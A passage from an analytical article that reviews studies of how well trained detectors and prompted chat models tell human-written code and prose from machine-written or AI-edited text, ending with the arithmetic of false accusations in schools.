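The choices left to programmers are mostly names, comments, layout and how much to guard against errors. Xu and colleagues compared 200 of their pairs of human and ChatGPT code by hand. ChatGPT took the function's name from the description in about 95% of cases. Asked to "add a request, response pair to this cassette", it named the function add_request_response_pair, while the human programmer had named it "append". It nearly always gave variables meaningful names, but people often wrote "o" for an object. In a function that looks up a port number, ChatGPT explicitly returned −1 if it found no port, whereas the human version returned whatever it found.

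These habits are hard to spot by eye. Xu and colleagues showed two groups, 21 Python developers and 23 Java developers, 20 functions each without comments. Both groups were correct about 50% of the time.

Some of the differences between the human and ChatGPT code in HMCorp come from how Xu and colleagues built the dataset. ChatGPT worked from only a short description and sometimes left a placeholder instead of the details. Its Python functions average 8 lines, while the human ones average 14, so a trained detector could do fairly well using length alone.

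### GPT-4 and GPT-4o against trained detectors

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned five encoders on HMCorp, and all of them scored above 0.9 on every measure in both Python and Java, even with the comments removed. They also asked GPT-4 to answer "True" or "False" for a sample of 50 human and 50 ChatGPT functions in each language. GPT-4 flagged two of the 50 ChatGPT functions in Python, none in Java, and no human functions. On the same samples, the best encoder was right 98% of the time in Python and 94% in Java.

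Xu and colleagues also calculated scores from GPT-4's probabilities of "True" and "False", which gave an AUROC of 0.382 for Python and 0.486 for Java. Both are below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so GPT-4's failure was not just a bias towards "human".

GPT-4o did no better in 2025. For *CoDet-M4*, Orel, Azizov and Nakov (2025) collected about 500,000 programs in C++, Python and Java, roughly half of them written by GPT-4o and four small open models, and removed all comments. GPT-4o and the trained detectors in the table had the same task, to classify programs as human-written or machine-written. Recall is averaged over the two classes, and all figures are percentages.

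| Detector | Recall | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 42.8 | 33.7 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4o, one example | 41.8 | 41.5 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o, three examples | 41.6 | 40.9 | 42.1 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (likelihood-based) | 65.1 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
| SVM on measured code features | 72.4 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| CatBoost (decision trees) on the same features | 88.8 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 95.7 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
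| UniXcoder, fine-tuned | 98.7 | 98.7 | 98.7 |

Without examples, GPT-4o scored a macro-F1 of 33.7, about what it would get by giving every program the same label. Its accuracy was 41%, below the 50% it would get that way. A model gets this combination of scores when it gives nearly nine programs in ten the same label and is usually wrong about the rest. Adding an example made GPT-4o's answers more balanced but no more accurate.

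Orel and colleagues also report GPT-4o's one-example results for each generator. They call this authorship identification, but the figures fit a simpler measure, the share of each generator's programs that GPT-4o labelled machine-written. That share was highest for its own code, at 66.7%, against 37.5% to 55.6% for the other four generators. This is not good evidence that GPT-4o recognises its own code, because it labelled human programs machine-written about as often. It caught about half of the machine programs on average, so a recall of 41.8% over both classes means that it labelled only about a third of the human programs correctly.

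The paper doesn't give the number of programs GPT-4o judged. The five shares all match simple fractions such as 5/9, 3/8 and 11/20, which suggests around 20 programs per generator. With a sample that small, GPT-4o's results could be due to guessing and bad luck.

The encoders' scores also overstate how well they detect machine-written code. In the test set, 92% of the programs from LeetCode, a site with practice problems, are machine-written, while about three-quarters of those from GitHub and the contest site Codeforces are human. A detector that called everything from LeetCode machine-written and everything else human would be right about 80% of the time. UniXcoder must have learned more than that, because its macro-F1 was at least 96 within each source. CatBoost's 88.8 is less impressive given how well the source alone predicts the answer.

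### What models look at when they guess

Barkhordar and Thapa asked whether a chat model can tell which model wrote a program. All their programs are machine-written, so the results don't measure detection directly, but they show which features of code affect a model's judgement.

In the first test, a model saw its own solution next to another model's and had to pick its own. GPT-5 was right 81.9% of the time against Grok 4 Fast. GPT-5's solutions averaged 18 lines and always had a docstring, while Grok's averaged 7 lines and rarely had one. A rule that always picks the longer solution would have been right 97.5% of the time. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, which also documents its code, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 47.9%.

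Haiku scored 83.9% against DeepSeek-V3, whose solutions are short, and 31.5% against GPT-5. Across the 14 pairings, a model's accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often its own solution was the longer one. Most of the models seem to have picked the longer and better documented solution as their own. DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the shortest code, was right only about 30% of the time against each of its three opponents.

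Documentation misled GPT-5.3-Codex even more when it had to pick Claude Opus 4.6's solution from a pair. It was right only 7.8% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it could clearly tell the two styles apart, but it attributed the documented solution to Claude. Claude Haiku does write docstrings for 98% of these exercises, but Opus wrote them for only 7 of 257.

Barkhordar and Thapa repeated the tests on the stripped programs, which passed the same checks as the originals. Ten of the 12 results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and the other two tracked a length difference that remained after stripping. GPT-5's accuracy against Grok fell from 81.9% to 45.2%. Yet a simple classifier trained on short runs of characters distinguished GPT-5's stripped code from other models' code 93% to 96% of the time. As with the hidden states of models reading prose,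 training on labelled examples could reveal evidence that prompting did not.

If models judge human and machine code by the same cues, a student could evade detection by asking for code without comments. Barkhordar and Thapa tested mostly small or fast models on very short programs, so stronger models given longer programs might use better cues.

### Trained detectors on unfamiliar code

Trained detectors pick up the remaining traces, but mainly in the languages and kinds of program they were trained on. Demirok, Kutlu and Mergen (2025) had six models solve 800 programming problems in Java, Python and Go for *MultiAIGCD*. CodeBERTa, an encoder they fine-tuned on all three languages, had an F1 of 0.95 to 0.98 on the machine class. When they trained it on two languages and tested it on the third, its F1 was 0.79 on Java, 0.77 on Python and 0.07 on Go. Two other trained detectors got 0.31 and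 0.12 on Go. Flagging every Go program would have scored about 0.75, so these detectors must have missed most of the machine-written ones.

Demirok and colleagues also held out one generator at a time and conclude that this does little harm, but their F1 scores include two exceptions. Each test combined one generator's programs with all the human ones, so false alarms lowered F1 more than before. By a rough calculation from its earlier error rates, CodeBERTa would have scored about 0.86 on this mixture even if the unfamiliar generator had caused no extra errors. It scored 0.86 to 0.92 on four of the generators, but only 0.67 on Llama 3.3 and 0.70 on OpenAI's o3-mini.

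Code that a model has only repaired is even harder to detect. CodeBERTa's F1 was 0.72 to 0.81 when the model had fixed a human-written program that crashed. In *CoDet-M4*, UniXcoder flagged 65% of programs in which a model had rewritten a person's code or filled its gaps. Training it with a third label for such code raised its macro-F1 to 0.86 at telling human, machine and mixed code apart.

Trained detectors do worse on code written for a new purpose than on code in a new language. UniXcoder's macro-F1 fell from 98.7 to 89.0 on new languages, and to 55.0 on very short programs and code fragments. Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) found the same on a much larger scale in *AICD Bench*. They trained detectors on solutions to algorithmic problems in three languages and tested them on a million programs, including research code, general software and code in other languages. The trained detectors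 averaged a macro-F1 of 63 on familiar languages and purposes, 42 on new languages, and 20 on new purposes.

They also prompted two chat models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and its open-weight Gemma 3 27B, with a 5% sample of the same test.

| Detector | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning first | 62.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B, verdict only | 58.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, verdict only | 57.2 |
| Random guessing | 45.7 |
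| Fast-DetectGPT | 45.0 |
| Best trained detector (SVM on word counts) | 43.1 |
| Best fine-tuned encoder (DeBERTa) | 34.1 |

Here the prompted models beat every trained detector, even though neither is a strong model by late-2026 standards. A macro-F1 of 62 is still too low to act on. The trained detectors did worse than guessing because they flagged too much human code. Six of them score exactly 18.0, which is what a detector gets if it labels everything machine-written when 78% of the programs are human. (The score for random guessing implies that share.) A better cut-off might have improved some of their scores, but the study doesn't report AUROC, which would help check this.

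### Newer models on a small test

Djire's October 2026 study includes newer chat models. It uses 18 programming problems, each with one human solution and one from each of seven generators. None of the generators is newer than early 2024. The table gives the chat models' accuracy without extra guidance. Every column uses the same 18 human solutions, so differences between columns come only from the machine code.

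| Model asked | ChatGPT | Bing AI | GitHub Copilot | Code Llama | StarCoder | InstructCodeT5+ | Code-Whisperer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 77% | 76% | 82% | 82% | 85% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71% | 59% | 41% | 39% | 37% | 37% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 47% | 26% | 22% | 14% | 11% | 8% |

GPT-5-mini did well, beating the two code detectors and the commercial GPTZero, which were right 50% to 58% of the time. Sonnet and Gemini did worse than guessing on most generators, and their accuracy ranked the generators in the same order. Judging from their accuracy and F1 scores, Sonnet flagged about half of the human solutions, 16 of ChatGPT's 18 and only three of CodeWhisperer's, while Gemini flagged about 17 of the human solutions and two of CodeWhisperer's.

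This may be because both models associate machine authorship with the tidy code of recent chatbots. If so, they would tend to label tidy human solutions as machine-written and the rougher output of older coding models as human. When Sonnet was told to examine comments, names and libraries first, it correctly labeled nearly all the human solutions and its accuracy on ChatGPT's code rose to 94%, but it still caught only about three of StarCoder's 18 solutions.

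The same sort of guidance appeared to hurt GPT-5-mini, although some of its scores can't come from the full test. With one guided prompt, it had an accuracy of 83% on ChatGPT's code and an F1 of 0.40 on the human class. The test had 18 solutions of each kind, so an accuracy of 83% means about six errors, and F1 would then be at least about 0.8. Many human solutions must be missing from the calculation, perhaps because the model gave no readable answer for them.

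The two dedicated code detectors labelled everything machine-written. Djire attributes this to a "half-life", meaning that detectors go out of date as generators change, but an unfamiliar kind of program or a badly placed cut-off is a likelier cause. One of the two, GPTSniffer, was trained on ChatGPT's code, and ChatGPT is among the seven generators in this test. GPTSniffer's errors were also all on human solutions, which don't change with each new model. UniXcoder, as trained for *CoDet-M4*, caught 87% of the same 126 machine solutions, but that test included no human solutions, so it doesn't measure how many UniXcoder would have wrongly flagged.

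GPT-5-mini's result is promising, but 18 human solutions are too few to establish a false-positive rate. None of these studies tests the models that did best on prose, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so nobody has yet shown that chat models have caught up on code too. Sonnet 5's errors are a reason not to assume they have: it flagged about 9 of 18 human programs, while its successor, Sonnet 5.5, hardly ever flagged human prose in the test by Desai and colleagues. A fair test would compare the late-2026 models with a fine-tuned encoder on the same code, using unpublished human programs, output from current generators, and kinds of software that the encoder had not trained on.

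## Edited text, mixed authorship and false accusations

Most detection tests sort texts into human and machine, but much current writing is a mix of both. If a student drafts an essay and has ChatGPT fix the grammar, researchers may count a verdict of "AI" as right or wrong, depending on how they define AI writing.

### Where to draw the line

Claude correctly judged Kucharski's ten short stories to be human-written. Kucharski then asked GPT-5.5 to improve each one while keeping its meaning, tone and events, and Claude strongly flagged five of the edited versions as machine-generated. One of GPT-5.5's edits changed a draught "clutching at my ankles" to one "worrying my ankles". It isn't obvious whether a detector should flag a human story that a model has edited in this way.

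Researchers use different definitions to decide when edited human text counts as AI-written. Desai and colleagues count any human text that a model has edited, even lightly. Some of their documents come from a benchmark whose lightest edits change a median of 2% of the words, or about eight words in a 400-word essay. Pangram classifies a text as AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold, which its makers set by comparing short runs of words.

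*CoCoNUTS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts a peer review of a scientific paper as human if a person supplied its substance, even if a model later polished or translated it. This follows the policy of ACL, a language-technology conference, which lets reviewers use a model to polish their language but not to produce the substance. Desai and colleagues reused some of these reviews but counted the polished ones as AI prose.

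AI editing leaves different stylistic traces from AI generation, not just weaker ones. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) measured 14 features of style in human, AI-generated and AI-edited texts. Generated texts had a more varied vocabulary and more even word use than human texts. Editing made vocabulary only slightly more varied and word use slightly less even. It mainly lowered the share of content words, a feature that does little to identify generated text.

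A simple classifier using these features separated edited from generated texts with an AUROC of 0.98, but edited from human-written texts with only 0.80. A neural detector trained on edited texts reached 0.97 on the second task, so editing leaves evidence, but a detector trained only to recognize generated text may well miss it.

### From a human draft to AI text in eight steps

OpAI-Bench, a benchmark by Bsharat and colleagues, covers the cases between the two extremes. Three models edit 15,722 human documents in eight steps. Each step applies one kind of edit to a larger share of the sentences, including those changed in earlier steps. A sentence counts as AI once a model has rewritten it.

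The prompted detectors receive the whole document as a numbered list of sentences and label each sentence. The table shows results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 on the student essays. Both ran with little or no reasoning, which may have lowered their scores. All figures are percentages.

| Step | Edit | Sentences edited | Haiku, accuracy | Haiku, F1 | GPT-5.4, accuracy | GPT-5.4, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
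| 0 | none | 0 | 91.2 | – | 99.7 | – |
| 1 | polish | 15 | 77.2 | 22.0 | 82.6 | 4.1 |
| 2 | paraphrase | 25 | 74.7 | 45.5 | 77.8 | 29.4 |
| 3 | change of style | 40 | 75.0 | 65.5 | 75.3 | 55.2 |
| 4 | shorten | 50 | 62.9 | 52.7 | 59.8 | 34.0 |
| 5 | expand | 60 | 69.8 | 69.7 | 66.1 | 58.2 |
| 6 | change of style | 75 | 75.2 | 81.5 | 67.3 | 71.9 |
| 7 | paraphrase | 90 | 66.0 | 77.5 | 45.1 | 56.1 |
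| 8 | polish | 100 | 64.3 | 78.0 | 38.4 | 54.0 |

Neither accuracy nor F1 means the same thing at every step. At step 0 there are no AI sentences, so F1 is meaningless and accuracy is the share of human sentences that the detector did not flag. At step 8 every sentence counts as AI, so accuracy is the share it flagged. A detector that never flagged anything would be about 85% accurate at step 1, 50% at step 4 and 0% at step 8. GPT-5.4's 82.6% accuracy at step 1 is lower than that detector's score, and it missed 98% of the polished sentences.

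Those misses by GPT-5.4 are understandable. The polishing prompt was for light corrections to grammar and fluency, and many teachers would also say a person wrote the result.

Scores drop at step 4, where half the sentences are AI-edited and the edit shortens them. Bsharat and colleagues separated the two factors by holding the share of edited sentences fixed and changing only the type of edit. The prompted models still did worse on shortened sentences than on expanded ones. One likely reason is that expanding a sentence adds words chosen by the editing model, while shortening mostly removes the writer's words.

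The start and end of the process are easier to interpret, because every flag is wrong at the start and right at the end. The table gives the percentage each detector flagged in the untouched originals, then in the fully edited versions. RADAR and Fast-DetectGPT judge whole documents and the others judge sentences, so the two groups aren't directly comparable.

| Detector | Essays | Government reports | News | Scientific abstracts |
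|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, prompted | 8.8 → 64.3 | 3.6 → 30.7 | 8.1 → 27.3 | 46.8 → 71.7 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.3 → 38.4 | 2.4 → 15.3 | 0.1 → 19.5 | 1.4 → 22.5 |
| GenAI-Sentence, trained | 48.3 → 76.4 | 79.4 → 80.1 | 68.6 → 68.8 | 75.0 → 92.0 |
| RADAR, trained | 28.8 → 55.8 | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.1 → 2.0 | 0.7 → 0.2 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, likelihood-based | 16.3 → 12.1 | 41.7 → 18.9 | 47.7 → 23.9 | 17.5 → 12.2 |

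Fast-DetectGPT flagged the originals more often than the edited versions in all four kinds of writing. It barely distinguished lightly polished reports from untouched ones, flagging 44.2% and 41.7% of them respectively. Bsharat and colleagues write that it detects early edits in reports and news, where its F1 at step 1 is 61.3% and 65.0%. But every document at step 1 counts as AI, so F1 there depends only on how often the detector flags text, and doesn't reflect how often it flags the originals.

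GenAI-Sentence has the highest F1 on the fully edited texts, up to 95.8% on abstracts, because it flags most sentences regardless of who wrote them. On reports and news, it flags human and edited sentences equally often.

The prompted models did better than this, though neither did well. Haiku caught more edited sentences than GPT-5.4 but also flagged more human ones. By the bell-curve estimate used earlier for ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 was better at telling edited sentences from human ones in three of the four kinds of writing, even though Haiku had the higher F1 on fully edited text in all four. Detectors that Bsharat and colleagues trained on the benchmark were generally steadier, but their results still varied with the kind of writing and the model that did the editing.

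### Asking about ideas as well as prose

The strongest models of late 2026 detect AI editing much more often. When a model had written up, rewritten or polished a human text, the best closed models that Desai and colleagues tested attributed the prose to AI in 77% to 83% of cases. Some of those texts had changed very little, so part of the remaining 17% to 23% reflects disagreement about what counts as AI-written.

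The same prompt also included a question about who had the ideas, which is the more useful question for many schools. The table gives percentages of correct answers on the full corpus, which contains 8,539 reworked human texts and 16,149 wholly AI-generated texts.

| Model | Reworked human text: prose credited to AI | Reworked human text: ideas credited to a person | Wholly AI text: ideas credited to AI |
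|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 83.3 | 96.6 | 92.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.4 | 97.7 | 93.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.3 | 98.0 | 94.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.2 | 93.0 | 91.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38.5 | 88.0 | 86.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 25.8 | 95.1 | 24.8 |

The top three models attributed the ideas in a reworked text to AI only 2% to 3.4% of the time. A school that allows AI polishing could therefore ask a model who supplied the ideas, and it would wrongly accuse few of the students who used AI that way. But "reworked" also covers an essay that a model wrote from a student's notes, so a school that forbids this would still need to ask who wrote the prose. Nemotron's 95.1% reflects only its tendency to attribute everything to people.

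Earlier models could not separate substance from style, even when the prompt told them to judge only substance. Chen and colleagues gave them the three-way version of the task. Reviews that people wrote, including polished and translated ones, were "human". Reviews that a model generated, including paraphrased ones, were "AI". If a model had cut parts of a person's review and added its own criticisms, the answer was "mix". The table gives F1 in per cent, averaged over the three classes and for the mixed class alone.

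| Model | Average, no examples | Average, one example per class | Mixed class, one example per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 39.8 | 59.0 | 39.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 35.6 | 45.8 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.4 | 30.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22.8 | 26.2 | 16.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 19.0 | 25.1 | 5.7 |

The classes are the same size, so a model that always answered "human" would average 16.7%, and one that guessed would average 33.3%. Without examples, DeepSeek and Qwen3 scored close to 16.7%, which again suggests answer bias. Examples improved the scores of all five models, but only Gemini clearly did better than guessing.

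Reasoning made Gemini worse at detection. Gemini's reasoning is hidden, so Chen and colleagues read the reasoning of Qwen3 and DeepSeek instead, and found that it often drifted back to stylistic features such as overly polished transitions.

Chen and colleagues' own trained detector, CoCoDet, averaged 98.2%, but they had trained it on 80% of the same collection, and the reviews' subject matter may have helped it. All the purely human reviews date from 2022 or earlier, while the collection also includes model-written reviews of papers from 2023 to 2025. A review that discusses a 2024 method is therefore very likely to be AI-written, whatever its substance. They trained CoCoDet to recognise sources of content, which could make it more sensitive to this clue.

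### Imitation, short texts and second-language writers

Trained detectors also miss some AI-written text. Epoch AI had three mid-2026 models write 297 passages in the style of particular authors, then ran three commercial detectors on the passages. The table gives the share of passages that each detector failed to label as AI.

| Detector | All | Fiction | Blogs | Scientific writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
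| Pangram | 10% | 1% | 4% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 11% | 2% | 6% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 18% | 5% | 19% | 29% |

The overall figures for Pangram and GPTZero are slightly high because Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss. Counting it as a catch lowers them to 6% and 9%. All three do worst on scientific writing, perhaps because its conventions leave authors less room for an individual style. Epoch AI did not test prompted chat models, so these figures don't show whether such models would do better.

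The passages were all about 500 words long. Shorter texts are harder for a simple statistical reason. Suppose that each word adds a little independent evidence. The gap between the average human and machine scores, measured in standard deviations, then grows with the square root of the length. If the gap is 3 at 400 words, it is 1.5 at 100 words. A cut-off that flags 1% of human texts sits 2.33 standard deviations above the human average, so the detector catches about 75% of the machine texts at 400 words and only about 20% at 100. (The starting gap is invented, and real words aren't independent, but the direction holds.)

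Desai and colleagues found the same pattern in a related task, naming the human author of a story. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author for 13.8% of stories under 500 words and 43.3% of stories over 4,000. Detection can still work on short texts, since Claude recognised as AI every story that GPT-5.5 wrote for Kucharski, all of them under 400 words. But a typical discussion-board post is even shorter, and GPT-5.4 failed on most single sentences in OpAI-Bench even after several rounds of editing.

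Second-language writers are at risk for a different reason. They tend to use common words and familiar constructions, to which a language model assigns high probability, so a likelihood-based detector may misclassify their writing as machine-generated. A prompted model also takes mistakes into account, usually as evidence of a human author, as Fable did when it judged the lantern story.

The corpus of Desai and colleagues includes 657 essays by learners of English, presumably among the 9,687 English human documents on which the team measured false positives. Pangram flagged none of those documents and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one, so Carbon flagged at most one of the essays, or 0.15%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol flagged ten documents each, which gives a looser upper limit of 1.5% of the essays for each model.

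These results are reassuring about learners who write unaided, but they don't cover a learner who drafts in Korean and has a model translate the draft, or who runs a finished essay through a grammar tool that rewrites sentences. The tool removes the errors that suggested a human author, and the essay then counts as AI-written under the strictest definition. The choice of definition therefore affects these students more than most.

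### The arithmetic of an accusation

A low error rate can still produce many false accusations, because honest writers usually far outnumber dishonest ones. Suppose a machine wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and a detector catches 95 of those 100. If its false-positive rate is 4.59%, as GPT-5.5's was on passages chosen for their difficulty, it also flags 41 of the 900 human essays. About 30% of the 136 flagged students wrote their own essays.

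At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the same detector flags four or five human essays, and about 95% of its flags are correct. The general formula is

share of flags that are correct = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and p is the share of essays that a machine wrote. That last number is the one nobody knows. If a machine wrote only 20 of the 1,000 essays, the detector catches 19. At 4.59% it also flags 45 innocent students, so most of its accusations are false. At 0.5% it flags five, or about one in five of all the students it flags.

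Permitted AI editing can make a detector's flags less reliable than either of its error rates does. The class in the earlier example had 100 machine-written essays and 900 other students. If 200 of those 900 used a model to polish their drafts, as the rules allowed, a detector that attributes the prose in 80% of such essays to AI would flag 160 of them. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.5% on the 700 untouched essays, only about 37% of all flags would point to a machine-written essay, although almost all the flags would be correct under a definition that counts AI-polished prose as AI text.

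Asking about ideas instead would reduce the 160 to about four, at Gemini 4 Carbon's error rate of 2%. So a school should decide what it forbids before it chooses a detector or a question, and should test the detector on essays that students polished with permission.

Checking an essay with a second detector protects against false accusations less than it seems to, because detectors read the same text and look for similar things. Their explanations largely cite the same evidence, so a writing style that misleads one is likely to mislead another. If their errors were independent, two detectors with false-positive rates of 0.5% would both flag the same innocent student about once in 40,000 essays, but the actual rate is likely to be higher. In the Granta case, Claude and Pangram reached the same conclusion, but the people who examined the author's drafts disagreed.

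### What the explanation is worth

Written reasons make a chat model's verdict look more like evidence than a bare score does, and the reasons have some basis. Desai and colleagues report that they match earlier findings about AI writing: hedged assertions suggest AI prose, a stated moral suggests AI ideas, and precise technical detail suggests a person's ideas. On another task, identifying who wrote peer reviews, a model with web search checked 5,414 factual claims in such explanations and found support for 95.9%.

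The reasons a chat model gives can be true of the text without being the basis for its verdict. Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date as proof that a text was human-written, yet changing the dates hardly ever changed its answer. So neither a student who rebuts every listed reason nor a teacher who finds the reasons convincing has shown whether the verdict was right. Many of the reasons are also impossible to rebut, since nobody can prove, for example, that they came up with a tidy closing line by themselves.

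A model's reasons are useful when a person can check them without trusting the model. If the model points to a quotation that looks invented, the teacher can look it up in the book. If it points to a sudden change of style halfway through, the teacher can ask the student about that passage or read the earlier drafts. The evidence against the student is then the missing quotation or the inability to explain the passage, which would count just as much if no detector had been involved. An invented quotation doesn't prove that a machine wrote the text, since people make up quotations too.

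If one of the strongest models judges a story to be machine-generated, a magazine can fairly ask the writer for notes and drafts before publication. That judgment is a poor reason to announce a suspicion afterwards, because editors can't tell from the text alone whether a model wrote the story or tidied its sentences, and their rules may treat those very differently. The same applies to schools, but a student may have kept no drafts. A school that intends to rely on drafts needs to tell students, before the assignment starts, to keep them.
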